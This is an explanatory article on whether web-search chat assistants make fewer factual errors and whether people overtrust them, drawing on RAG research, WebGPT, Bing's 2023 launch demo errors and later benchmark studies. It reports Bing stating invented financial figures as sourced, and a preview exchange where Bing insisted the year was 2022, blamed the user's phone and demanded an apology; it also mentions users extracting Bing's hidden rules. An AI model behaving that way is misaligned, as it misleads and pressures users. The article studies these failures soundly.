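# Do chat assistants with web search make fewer factual errors, and do people trust them too much?

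## How a search assistant writes an answer, and what would count as success

A search assistant is a chat system or answer box that retrieves web pages and writes a reply from them. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Microsoft's Copilot, and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its list of links. The large search companies adopted the format in February 2023, when Microsoft put OpenAI's chat technology into Bing.

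The reply is written by a language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. Without search, the model answers from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which store a good deal of factual knowledge, though imperfectly. It can write false statements as fluently as true ones. These false statements are usually called hallucinations, though some researchers use the word for any statement that lacks a source, whether or not it is true. To reduce these errors, search assistants use retrieval grounding, which gives the model documents fetched for the question so that it can base its answer on them as well as on its parameters.

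Supporters hoped that adding web search to chat assistants would reduce factual errors, while critics worried that people would believe the remaining errors. Both could be right, because an assistant's accuracy and its readers' trust are separate questions.

### From question to cited answer

The question "What is the number of a 24-hour advice nurse?" is a useful example for explaining how a search assistant works, because it looks simple but the right number depends on who is asking. In March 2020, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, searched Google for such a number for a friend who needed medical attention but was afraid of catching COVID-19 in an emergency room. No chatbot was involved. As Bender told UW News in 2022, a snippet on the results page gave a number for the university's own service. After a long hold, the friend reached a nurse who couldn't help because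 the friend had the wrong medical plan.

The model first either answers from its parameters or issues a search command. If it skips the search when asked for a phone number, it will probably make one up. Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Part of the difference comes from the instructions companies give their models. When the researchers gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts on which it searched fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as for GPT-5.3-chat. Searching too often may also make answers less accurate. On the prompts where Claude searched,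 an automated judge rated its answers slightly less factual than the ones it gave with search disabled, though the other three models' answers were rated more factual with search.

Next, the assistant writes its search queries. ChatGPT typically does this by rewriting the user's question into one or more shorter ones. *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, gives the example of a researcher's question about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT turns it into "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then sends a narrower query once the first results are in. Google describes a similar step, called query fan-out, in which a question about a weedy lawn sets off several searches at once, including one for herbicides and another for ways to treat weeds without chemicals. Queries can lack important details because the rewriting drops them or because the user never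 gave them. Nearly 80% of the user prompts that Amani and colleagues studied in donated chat logs ran past 20 words, while almost all the queries stayed under about 15. In the nurse case, the asker doesn't know that the medical plan matters, so no query mentions it. Later queries also borrow terms from earlier results, so a mistake in the first round can affect the rest.

A search engine then ranks pages for each query. A page can rank high because it is popular or because its owner has optimised it for search, even if it is out of date or written for different patients. The choice of engine probably matters more than users realise. In the donated logs, ChatGPT's search returned about 14 addresses per query and DeepSeek's about five. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results behind ChatGPT and Grok, but Amani and colleagues found neither site in Claude's results.

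Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a page the model in a commercial product then reads, but OpenAI has described an early research system in full. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. At each turn the model received the question, part of the current page and a short summary of its actions so far, and had to issue one command: run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, or quote a passage. When browsing ended, it had to write the answer using only the question and the passages it had quoted. In the nurse example, the model could quote the passage containing the number but leave out the line further down the page that restricts the service to members of one plan.

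The model can introduce errors when it paraphrases and merges sources. For example, it may join one hospital's number to another hospital's opening hours. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining false statements were usually slips in paraphrase or synthesis, and rarely wild inventions. The model can also add information that isn't in any page it retrieved. Amani and colleagues broke replies into single claims and could not trace upwards of 15 to 20% of them to any retrieved page. Those claims had the lowest factuality scores.

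Last, the assistant attaches citations. The link can lead to a page that covers advice nurses but gives a different number. Amani and colleagues found many claims that were supported by a different cited page, or by a page the assistant had retrieved but never cited. OpenAI warns users that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and tells them to open the source and check.

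### Why researchers expected retrieval to help

With so many places to go wrong, the optimism needs explaining. Much of it goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who gave the technique its name. They wanted to separate two kinds of memory: the model's parameters, which are costly to change and impossible to read, and a collection of documents, which anyone can inspect and edit. Their collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever scores the passages against the question and keeps the best five or ten. A generator, the language model BART, then writes with the question and a passage in front of it. In the simpler of their two versions the chance of a given answer is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

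*p*(answer | question) ≈ Σ *p*(passage | question) × *p*(answer | question, passage)

The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how relevant a passage is, and the second is the generator's probability of the answer given that passage. So if the retriever gives a bad passage a high relevance score, the answers that passage supports become more probable.

The clearest gain was in keeping facts up to date. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one, using a Wikipedia copy from either date. They swapped the copies without retraining the system. With the matching copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 copy, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders, and with the 2018 copy, only 12% of the 2016 leaders. The accuracy of such a system therefore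 depends heavily on its documents, and Lewis and colleagues conceded that no document collection is likely to be entirely factual.

The second reason is that search can help with rare facts. A model learns little in training about something that only a few pages mention, but looking it up takes only one good page. The evidence in the 2020 paper is indirect but suggestive. On a standard set of factual questions, a model with 11 billion parameters and no access to documents matched the reference answer 34.5% of the time. The retrieval system, whose generator had 400 million parameters, reached 44.5%. In a more direct test of factuality, people compared quiz clues written by BART alone with clues written by BART plus retrieval. They judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain version more factual in 7.1%.

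An answer should also cite sources that a reader can check. WebGPT's designers wanted this because they needed people to grade its answers, and judging whether a quoted passage supports a claim is much quicker than researching whether the claim is true, which can take hours. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human browsing sessions. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest predicted score. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3's.

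However, in the same paper, a suitably prompted GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the TruthfulQA questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer, sometimes from very poor sources. In one case it told the user that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Its training also rewarded references that raters found convincing, which may not give a fair account of the evidence. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because their raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. Ordinary users presumably miss more, since they are not hired to look for errors.

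Still, the hope was reasonable, and it lasted. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Penn State, described a common version of it in Penn State News' *Q&A*. He said that search engines provide verified information with links and language models provide the conversation, so each makes up for what the other lacks.

### One answer or a list of links

*Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a proposal by four researchers at Google, began from the observation that people with a question would like to ask an expert but have to make do with a list of documents. Language models could write the expert's paragraph, but Metzler and colleagues called them dilettantes because they seem to know a lot, their knowledge is shallow, and they can't point to the documents it came from. They proposed replacing the search index with a single model that would learn the contents of the whole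 collection, along with an identifier for every document, so that it could write an answer and name its sources together. Asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, it would set out the evidence on both sides with references. In their account, a good response draws on authoritative sources, shows where its information comes from, avoids bias, covers different perspectives fairly and uses language the reader can follow. They admitted that even measuring all this was an unsolved research problem.

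Google instead kept the search index in its own product, while still aiming to give people a written answer. It now tells website owners that its AI features retrieve pages from the ordinary search index using the ordinary ranking systems.

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, criticized both the design and the ambition of the proposal. Their technical objections were that a language model learns which words go together but not what they mean, so its output can't serve as a trustworthy source, and that nothing in the design guaranteed a solid link between the text and the page cited for it. Retrieval partly answers the second objection, because a system that fetches a page first and writes from it has such a link, though an imperfect one.

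Their other objection applies however the system is built. They argued that people often search to explore their options, not just to look up a fact. Someone threatened with eviction types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from local governments, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A list of results lets the reader see that range and learn to tell the sources apart. A system that writes a single paragraph chooses among them out of the reader's sight. The paragraph also sounds final and tends to accept the premise of the question. In 2021 Google answered a query about the ugliest language in India by naming Kannada, which some 40 million people speak, when it should have challenged the question. Nakano and colleagues noticed that WebGPT, too, usually accepted a question's assumptions. The answer may also be untrue, and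 a reader who has seen nothing else has no easy way to discover the error.

Shah and Bender worked through scenarios and ran no experiment with users, so they showed that a single answer can hide things but not how often people are worse off as a result. They granted that a dialogue agent may do well enough when someone wants a known item, and that ordinary search has serious faults, including results that confirm stereotypes and look objective. Their two most memorable examples, Kannada and the advice nurse, both came from extracts on Google's ordinary results page. That suggests the objection is to giving answers in place of lists, a change that was well under way before chatbots arrived and that chat takes further. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender still complained that the field was rushing ahead without enough study of how people would use these tools.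 They had a point about that, but only experiments on users can settle the rest of their argument.

### Right, supported, believed

Judging a search assistant requires at least three separate measurements. Correctness is whether the answer is true. Citation support is whether the cited page backs up the statement beside it. Researchers often split citation support into recall, the share of statements supported by their citations, and precision, the share of citations that support their statements. An assistant might give the nurse the right number but link to a page that doesn't contain it. It might also accurately copy a number from the page it cites, but give a wrong answer because the hospital stopped using that number last year.

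An assistant can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. Abstaining reduces errors, but an assistant that always abstained would make no errors and be useless. TruthfulQA therefore scores truth and informativeness separately. WebGPT's answers to its questions were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time.

The third measurement concerns the reader's trust. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the answer is to be right. High trust is therefore not a fault in itself, but a reader who trusts every reply equally is badly calibrated, even if most of the replies are true. Psychologists have long known about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice when one's own knowledge or other available evidence should have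 prevented it. Nakano and colleagues raised the concern about search assistants early on. They wrote that WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3 but that its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations, and that the combination could lead to overreliance.

A little arithmetic shows why that matters:

share of questions that leave a false belief = error rate × share of wrong answers accepted

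Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot without search gets 20% of questions wrong and that its users accept 40% of the wrong answers. They then form a false belief on 8% of questions. Suppose adding search halves the errors to 10%, but users now accept 90% of the wrong answers because the replies carry links and sound well researched. Users then form a false belief on 9% of questions, slightly more than before. When search halves errors, it reduces false beliefs only if the acceptance rate for wrong answers less than doubles, which here means it stays below 80%.

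Users could accept a larger share of errors without becoming more gullible. If retrieval removes the absurd errors first, the subtle ones that remain are harder to catch, so an equally careful reader will accept a larger share of them. The formula also gives a wrong film date the same weight as a wrong drug dose, and it counts only false beliefs. In the invented example, right answers rose from 80% to 90% of the total, so users may well have learned more that is true, and many people would accept that trade-off.

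For most users, the fairest comparison is with what they would have learned from ordinary search, rather than from a chatbot without search. That baseline includes how often the pages are wrong and how often people believe them. People already trusted ordinary search. Aleksandra Urman, a computational social scientist at the University of Zurich, surveyed people about the extracts and summary panels on Google's results pages, and almost 80% considered them accurate, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Coming to Search Engines. Can You Trust Them?*, published in February 2023. In small focus groups at Penn State, by contrast, people told Yongnam Jung, a graduate student there, that they doubted ChatGPT's answers because it didn't give references as Google and Wikipedia do, Penn State News reported. Search assistants now give references, which removes that reason for doubt whether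 or not the references support the answers. But ordinary search can also give poor results. Bender's friend got the wrong nurse from an ordinary results page, and an assistant that first asked about the medical plan would have done better.

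## The launch of ChatGPT technology in Bing, February 2023

People make 10 billion searches a day. In its launch post of 7 February, Microsoft (2023) justified adding a chatbot to Bing by estimating that half of these searches go unanswered, because people use search engines for jobs they weren't designed for. Microsoft said the new Bing would go through results from across the web, write "complete answers" and cite all its sources. It ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft called faster and more accurate than ChatGPT. A sidebar in the Edge browser would summarise a long financial report, compare the figures with a competitor's and put them in a table.

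Hollister reported in *New Microsoft Bing will sometimes misrepresent the info it finds* that Microsoft warned in its FAQ that replies could sound convincing and still be incomplete or inaccurate, and told users to double-check the facts before acting on them. The advice is sensible, but following it removes much of the reason for asking for a summary.

Hollister and his colleagues at The Verge ran into the problem the same day, when they asked Bing what Microsoft had just announced. It described the new search engine correctly, but added a demonstration of "celebrity parodies" that they hadn't seen and a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that was two weeks old. The parodies may have come from Bing's own instructions. Users soon got the chatbot to print what looked like its hidden rules, which include celebrity parodies in a list of things it can write. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer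 who reproduced the rules in the blog post *Bing*, thought the text was genuine because several people had extracted nearly the same thing by different methods.

### Checking the demonstration

At the launch event, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft marketing executive, showed searches that his team had recorded the day before. He opened the investor page of Gap, the clothing retailer, and asked Bing for the key takeaways from its third-quarter results. He called the summary "a massive time savings." Then he had Bing compare Gap with Lululemon in a table.

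Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher who studies search engines, published his check of the demonstration on Monday 13 February in dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). He told CNBC, whose story ran in the South Western Times as *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*, that he noticed the mistakes only when he looked closely to compare Microsoft's launch with Google's. He found no problems with the first three searches, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* (2023). He did find errors in the financial summary. The table below compares Bing's figures with those in the earnings releases from Gap Inc. (2022) and lululemon (2022). "Adjusted" figures leave out one-off items such as the charges Gap took on its Yeezy line, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

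| Figure | Bing | Company's release |
|---|---|---|
| Gap net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | The same |
| Gap gross margin, adjusted | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% is the unadjusted figure) |
| Fall in Gap merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 370 adjusted, 480 unadjusted |
| Gap operating margin, adjusted | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% unadjusted) |
| Gap earnings per share, adjusted | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 unadjusted) |
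| Gap sales forecast | Full-year growth in the low double digits | Possible mid-single-digit fall in the fourth quarter |
| Gap forecasts for operating margin and earnings per share | About 7%; $1.60 to $1.75 | None |
| Gap cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Gap inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion |
| Lululemon gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% |
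| Lululemon earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Bing did copy Lululemon's cash and inventory correctly. Five researchers in Singapore and at Alibaba checked the same material in *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023). They counted three wrong figures out of six in each company's column of the comparison, but they missed the error in Gap's inventory figure, so the total is seven out of twelve. They also wrote that all the key figures in the Gap summary were inaccurate, which is too harsh, since the sales figures were right.

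Some of the people correcting Bing misread the same documents. Brereton swapped Gap's two merchandise-margin figures, and so marked a number wrong that matches the adjusted figure. CNBC gave Lululemon's adjusted earnings per share as $1.62, and *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) gave its adjusted operating margin as 19.4%. Both numbers are from the same quarter of 2021. These releases are evidently easy to misread, even for someone checking them. But the journalists took real numbers from the wrong column, whereas Zhao and colleagues couldn't find Bing's three wrong Lululemon figures anywhere in the release.

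### Where the errors came in

The demonstration probably included a wrong page, misreadings of the right page, and details missing from the source.

Bing most likely mixed up two products when it described a vacuum cleaner. It listed weak suction, noise and a short, 16-foot cord as cons of the Bissell Pet Hair Eraser Handheld Vacuum. Brereton opened the HGTV article that Bing cited, found none of these complaints, and pointed out that the vacuum in the article has no cord. Many people repeated this as proof that Bing had made the cord up. However, Bissell also sells a corded version under the same name, with a 16-foot cord, and both Brereton and Willison added corrections. The cited page still didn't support what Bing said about the cord, and a shopper who followed the link would have seen a different vacuum.

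The clearest example of Bing misreading a source is Gap's gross margin, where it took the 37.4% figure from the page but labeled it incorrectly. Bing may also have misread its sources when it listed top Japanese poets. Zhao and colleagues found that its birth and death dates for one of them, Eriko Kishida, conflicted with the page it referenced. Bing also listed Gackt, a rock singer, though the Wikipedia article about him mentions no poems.

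Some of the details Bing gave seem to have no source. Neither 5.9% nor $0.42 appears in Gap's release. Bing also wrote that Gap had "reaffirmed" its full-year forecast, which the company had withdrawn in August. The preview that Microsoft opened to the public had the same fault. Kelly reported in *Microsoft's Bing AI demo called out for several errors* that when CNN asked for Meta's fourth-quarter results, Bing put revenue at $34.12 billion "according to the press release". The real figure was $32.17 billion, and Bing wrote that revenue had risen in a year when it fell.

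After the first week of testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a plan to send the model four times as much grounding data for questions about things like numbers from financial reports. The model may therefore have received only part of Gap's release and filled in the rest, rather than changing numbers it had. Brereton also allowed that the forecasts might have come from some other document. Even so, the model should have abstained when a figure was missing, and Microsoft had apparently told it to. Under the leaked rules, when search results don't fully answer a question, the chatbot should use only the facts in them and add nothing of its own.

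The source of Bing's errors about the Mexico City bars is harder to determine. Bing gave El Almacen's hours as 5 pm to 11 pm, while the listing site that Zhao and colleagues consulted had 7 pm to 3 am. For Guadalajara de Noche, Bing gave 8 pm to 3 am, against a listed 5:30 pm to 12:30 or 1:30 am. For El Marra, it gave a closing time half an hour later than the listed one and added Sunday hours. Listing sites are often out of date, and outsiders can't tell which pages Bing read, so it may have correctly copied a page that was wrong. Brereton, who judged the descriptions, had thought only the Guadalajara de Noche entry seemed accurate.

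Bing made a different kind of error during the public preview. On 12 February, a user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. The film had been in cinemas for two months, but Bing replied that it was not yet out, according to screenshots described by Fortune (2023): "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." When the user objected, Bing contradicted itself and insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and eventually asked for an apology. Willison, who reproduced the exchange at length, thought the screenshots were real but had no proof.

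If the reported exchanges are real, Bing's mistake about the film may have come from a page written before the film's release, or from the model's knowledge, which ended in 2021 according to the leaked rules. But Bing started with the correct date and drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a better page about cinema times would not necessarily have prevented that. Microsoft later blamed odd behaviour on chats of 15 or more questions. That might explain the quarrel, but not the mistake about the film, which came at the start.

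The misreadings and the unsupported figures show why retrieval alone can't guarantee accuracy. A fetched page changes which words the model is likely to write next, but the model can still write a different number from the one on the page. In the formula from Lewis and colleagues, the generator chooses the words, however good the passage is. In Gap's case, Mehdi had chosen the page himself, so a better ranking of search results could not have helped. Bing's own engineers, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing*, similarly say that ordinary search estimates how likely a page is to be relevant, while grounding has to measure how strong the evidence is.

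Retrieval also helped in the same demonstration. Bing correctly reported Gap's sales for the autumn of 2022, which a model whose knowledge stopped in 2021 could not have known. No one knows how often Bing was wrong overall. Zhao and colleagues found at least 21 pieces of content across 12 of Microsoft's examples that the cited sources did not support, but they didn't count how many statements the examples contained, and an unsupported statement can still be true. The examples were also not a representative sample, because Microsoft picked them to impress people and critics then reported the ones that failed.

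### Six days and one day

Brereton's post appeared six days after the event, and he wrote that no one had noticed the errors until then. Google's mistake was noticed in about a day. On 6 February, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, with a sample question about what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard's third suggestion was that the telescope took "the very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay posted a correction on 7 February, according to Neowin's *Google's Bard chatbot AI gets its facts wrong*. After Reuters reported the error, shares in Google's parent company fell about 8%, reducing its market value by roughly $100 billion.

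Gordon took the longer time before Bing's errors were noticed as a sign that employees and users trust well-written answers, so that mistakes at a public event might go unnoticed for days. The suspicion is reasonable, but the delay is weak evidence for it. Few people watching the demonstration had reason to care about Gap's operating margin, so their silence doesn't show that they believed the figure. Those who did believe it may have trusted Microsoft more than the chatbot, since they could expect the company to have checked its own recorded demonstration. Others had also begun checking. OnMSFT noted that another author had found errors in the demonstration and accused Brereton of plagiarism. Brereton denied this, saying that several people had had the same idea.

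Bard's mistake was also easier to catch than Bing's. An astronomer could reject Bard's sentence from memory, and Google's tweet drew over a million views, according to TechSpot's *Google AI chatbot Bard dishes up wrong answer in first demo*. To catch Bing's errors, someone had to compare its answer with Gap's release line by line. Two launches are too few to separate the effect of trust from the effect of how hard the errors were to catch.

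Microsoft's own failure is harder to excuse. Its staff had a day with the recorded searches and good reason to check them, but either nobody did or nobody was concerned by the errors. Mehdi praised the summary for saving time, but it saves much less if someone has to read the report afterwards. This looks like overreliance by the people who had written the warning, though it is a single anecdote about a marketing event.

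Microsoft reported that 71% of the ratings on Bing's AI answers in the first week were a thumbs up. But a user who believes a wrong answer may well give it a thumbs up, so these ratings don't show how accurate the answers were.

### Two predictions about trust

That month, researchers and people in the industry were already speculating about how such errors would affect trust. Aleksandra Urman told Scientific American that people might inherently trust an answer more when it comes in conversation than from a detached search engine. In support, the article cited a 2022 University of Florida study in which people who found a company's chatbot more human-like also trusted the company more. This finding is suggestive, but trusting a company such as Amazon is different from believing what its chatbot says about a product.

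In a survey by Urman, unpublished at the time, almost 80% of people thought Google's extracts and summary panels were accurate, and around 70% thought they were objective. But the survey didn't cover conversational search, and it can't show whether people trusted Google too much.

The opposite prediction was that visible errors would destroy trust. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who ran a rival AI search engine called Neeva, said that "early perception can have a very large impact", and Urman herself thought that enough mistakes could stop the public from seeing search engines as impartial arbiters of truth. The two predictions are compatible, because errors can only damage trust if people discover them, and people who believe a fluent answer are less likely to check it. Brereton told Vice, in *Bing's ChatGPT-Powered Search Has a Misinformation Problem* (2023), that people rely on search engines for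 quick, accurate answers and "aren't going to fact check the answers they get". If he was right, a chatbot could make many errors and still keep its users' trust, as long as few were as easy to spot as Bard's.

Microsoft kept Bing Chat despite the bad publicity and later renamed it Copilot. In February 2025 the company's head of search, Jordi Ribas, said that Bing had gained users, engagement and market share on PCs since the chatbot's launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Head of Search at Microsoft Touts Bings Growth & Power Of LLMs* (2025). This is Microsoft's own claim, and it leaves out phones. It is also about use, and people can use a tool without trusting it much. Researchers have since scored Bing Chat's citations against the pages it cited and studied people who use Copilot in the Edge browser.

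## The same model with search switched on and off

Microsoft's launch demonstration didn't compare Bing's answers with those of the same model without search, so it couldn't show whether search had helped. Researchers and companies have since tested this directly with many models by asking each question twice, once with a search tool and once without, and counting the errors. Search nearly always reduces errors, often by a lot, but a few models barely improve, and switching to a different model sometimes reduces errors more.

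### Long answers, checked claim by claim

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the test report published with its GPT-5 models, compares five models with web browsing on and off. OpenAI took the questions from two public tests. In FActScore, models write biographies of notable people. In LongFact, they give detailed answers about a particular person, place or other object, or about a broad concept.

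A long answer is rarely all right or all wrong, so OpenAI graded each claim separately. One copy of o3, an older OpenAI model, listed every factual claim relevant to the question. Other copies checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The hallucination rate in these tests is the share of claims that are wrong, so a biography with 50 claims and two errors scores 4%.

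The table combines two charts from OpenAI's card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The model gpt-5-thinking is the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, and mini and nano are smaller versions of it. The full-size model replaced o3, and mini replaced o4-mini. The last two rows show faster models, for which the charts give only the rate without browsing.

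| Model | LongFact, concepts (off → on) | LongFact, objects (off → on) | FActScore biographies (off → on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
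| gpt-5-main | 0.8% (off) | 1.3% (off) | 6.9% (off) |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% (off) | 1.1% (off) | 5.6% (off) |

Search reduced errors most in biographies, where it cut the error rates of both gpt-5-thinking and o3 by about three quarters. Biographies are full of dates, schools and job titles that few pages mention, so this fits the old argument that search helps most with rare facts. The models made fewer errors about broad concepts even without search. Search did not change the nano model's error rate on these, and o4-mini's rose, though the increase was small enough to be chance. Search also narrowed the relative gap between models. In biographies, o4-mini made ten times as many errors per claim as gpt-5-thinking without search and five times as many with it.

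The choice of model could still matter more than search. GPT-4o without search got 0.9% of its claims about concepts and 1.1% of its claims about objects wrong, while o3 with access to the whole web got 4.5% and 5.1% wrong. Their error rates on biographies were nearly the same, at 5.6% for GPT-4o and 5.7% for o3.

GPT-4o's lower error rate doesn't mean that it knew more, because a model can also keep its error rate low by sticking to safe, general statements. The charts don't show how many claims each answer contained. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of about 4,300 short factual questions, makes this harder because each question has one specific answer. OpenAI found that, without search, GPT-4o answered 52% of the questions wrongly and o3 46%.

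All the rates in the table depend on o3's grading. OpenAI checked a similar grader, which it runs on ChatGPT conversations, by having people judge the same claims independently. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. That is plausible, because checking many claims is tiring, but OpenAI was assessing its own tool. Grading mistakes could easily explain the gap between 0.7% and 1.1%, but they are much less likely to explain the one between 5.7% and 24.2%.

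The method may also slightly overstate how much search reduces errors. The grader checks claims on the web, so if a model copies a mistake from a popular page, the grader may find the same page and mark the claim true. A mistake the model makes from memory is less likely to have a page that supports it.

### Right answers that search spoils

Search can lower a model's overall error rate while still turning some right answers into wrong ones. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) counted how often right answers became wrong. For the current version of the paper, Kale tested four models in August 2026 on 783 short-answer questions, such as who ran a given company in 2021. All the facts dated from before May 2024, so the models could have learned them in training. With search enabled, each model could search up to twice but didn't have to.

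All four models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of two Anthropic models, went from 41.4% right to 74.7%, and GPT-5-mini from 52.3% to 84.6%. The larger models had less to gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 73.1% to 86.8% and GPT-5 from 75.5% to 90.7%. Here is what happened to Haiku's answers:

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Questions | Share of 783 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected: wrong without search, right with it | 295 | 38% |
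| Right both times | 210 | 27% |
| Wrong both times | 143 | 18% |
| Spoiled: right without search, wrong with it | 33 | 4% |
| Haiku chose not to search | 102 | 13% |

Search corrected 295 of Haiku's answers and made 33 correct ones wrong, or about nine corrections for each new error. The net gain is 262 answers, or 33 percentage points, which matches the rise in Haiku's accuracy.

That ratio looks so good partly because Haiku got so few answers right without search. Searching corrected 67% of the answers it would have got wrong and spoiled 14% of those it would have got right. If a model with the same two rates got 83% of the answers right without search, searching every time would gain it nothing, because it would spoil as many answers as it corrected. But stronger models also seem to search better. Haiku's rates would have given GPT-5 a gain of about 6 points, but it gained 15.

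Kale gives the same breakdown for the other models, but the counts for the two larger ones can't be right. GPT-5 is listed as answering 418 questions wrongly without search, but an accuracy of 75.5% would mean only about 192 wrong answers. The accuracy figures look sound, and Haiku's counts match them.

A model that searches only when it needs to would avoid much of the spoiling. In these tests GPT-5 was right on 92% of the questions it answered without searching, 85% of those where it searched once and 71% of those where it searched twice. The models probably searched more when the question was harder, which explains the pattern more simply than Kale's view that unnecessary searches do harm.

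Kale also asked the models to state their confidence in each answer. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 8 to 14 points without search, depending on the model, and 17 to 27 points with it. Kale concluded that search makes models overconfident, but overconfidence can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so even if it had claimed complete certainty every time, it would have been overconfident by only 9.3 points, and its reported gap is 17. Unless the figures are wrong, it must have given some of its right answers with too little confidence. If the gaps are anywhere near correct, a user who asks a model how sure it is will get a less reliable reply with search than without it.

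Models need search to answer questions about facts that have changed since training. Kale rewrote some of the questions to ask about the present, for example who runs the company now, and kept 288 whose answers had changed after the models learned them. The models searched on 88% to 94% of these and got all the others wrong. Overall, they answered 61% to 71% correctly. Search helped greatly, but about a third of the answers were still wrong, even though Kale had chosen questions that one or two ordinary searches should answer.

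### The search tool matters too

The models' own search tool was part of the problem. Kale sent the same 288 questions to Google, had each model summarise the titles and short extracts of the top two results, and let it answer from that summary with its built-in search switched off. This procedure is crude, and the models never opened a page, but accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%, which is 19 to 25 points higher than the same models achieved with built-in search.

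Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a newer model. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, they tested 13 models on 144 questions about news, sports, politics and other subjects where facts change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's built-in search. It did substantially worse with search tools from other companies. Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, did about equally well with a third-party tool and with a stand-in for OpenAI's search.

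How much search improves a model therefore depends on which search tool it uses. The companies may have trained their models to work with their own tools, which would explain GPT-5.4's result but not why GPT-5 did better in Kale's test with two extracts from Google.

All 13 models improved with search, by between 2 and 31 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, going from 34.0% to 64.6%. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller Google model, went from 15.3% to only 17.4%. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.4 without search did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with it (48.6% against 49.3%).

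Hu and colleagues drew deliberately hard questions from three existing collections. For one of these, SealQA, experts had rewritten each question until leading models consistently failed, and even the best model with search got only 56.2% of the SealQA questions right. With 144 questions in all, each is worth about 0.7 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers also checked the answer keys by hand, and 86% of the mistakes they found were answers that had gone out of date because the world or the web pages had changed.

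### When the right page is there and the answer is still wrong

To find out which step was failing, Hu and colleagues reran the questions that models had got wrong. They first checked whether the search had returned the pages needed for the answer. Then they gave the model only those pages. If it still answered incorrectly, they attributed the error to a failure to understand the evidence. If it answered correctly, they added the other pages the search had returned and asked again. If the answer was now wrong, they attributed the error to distraction by the extra pages.

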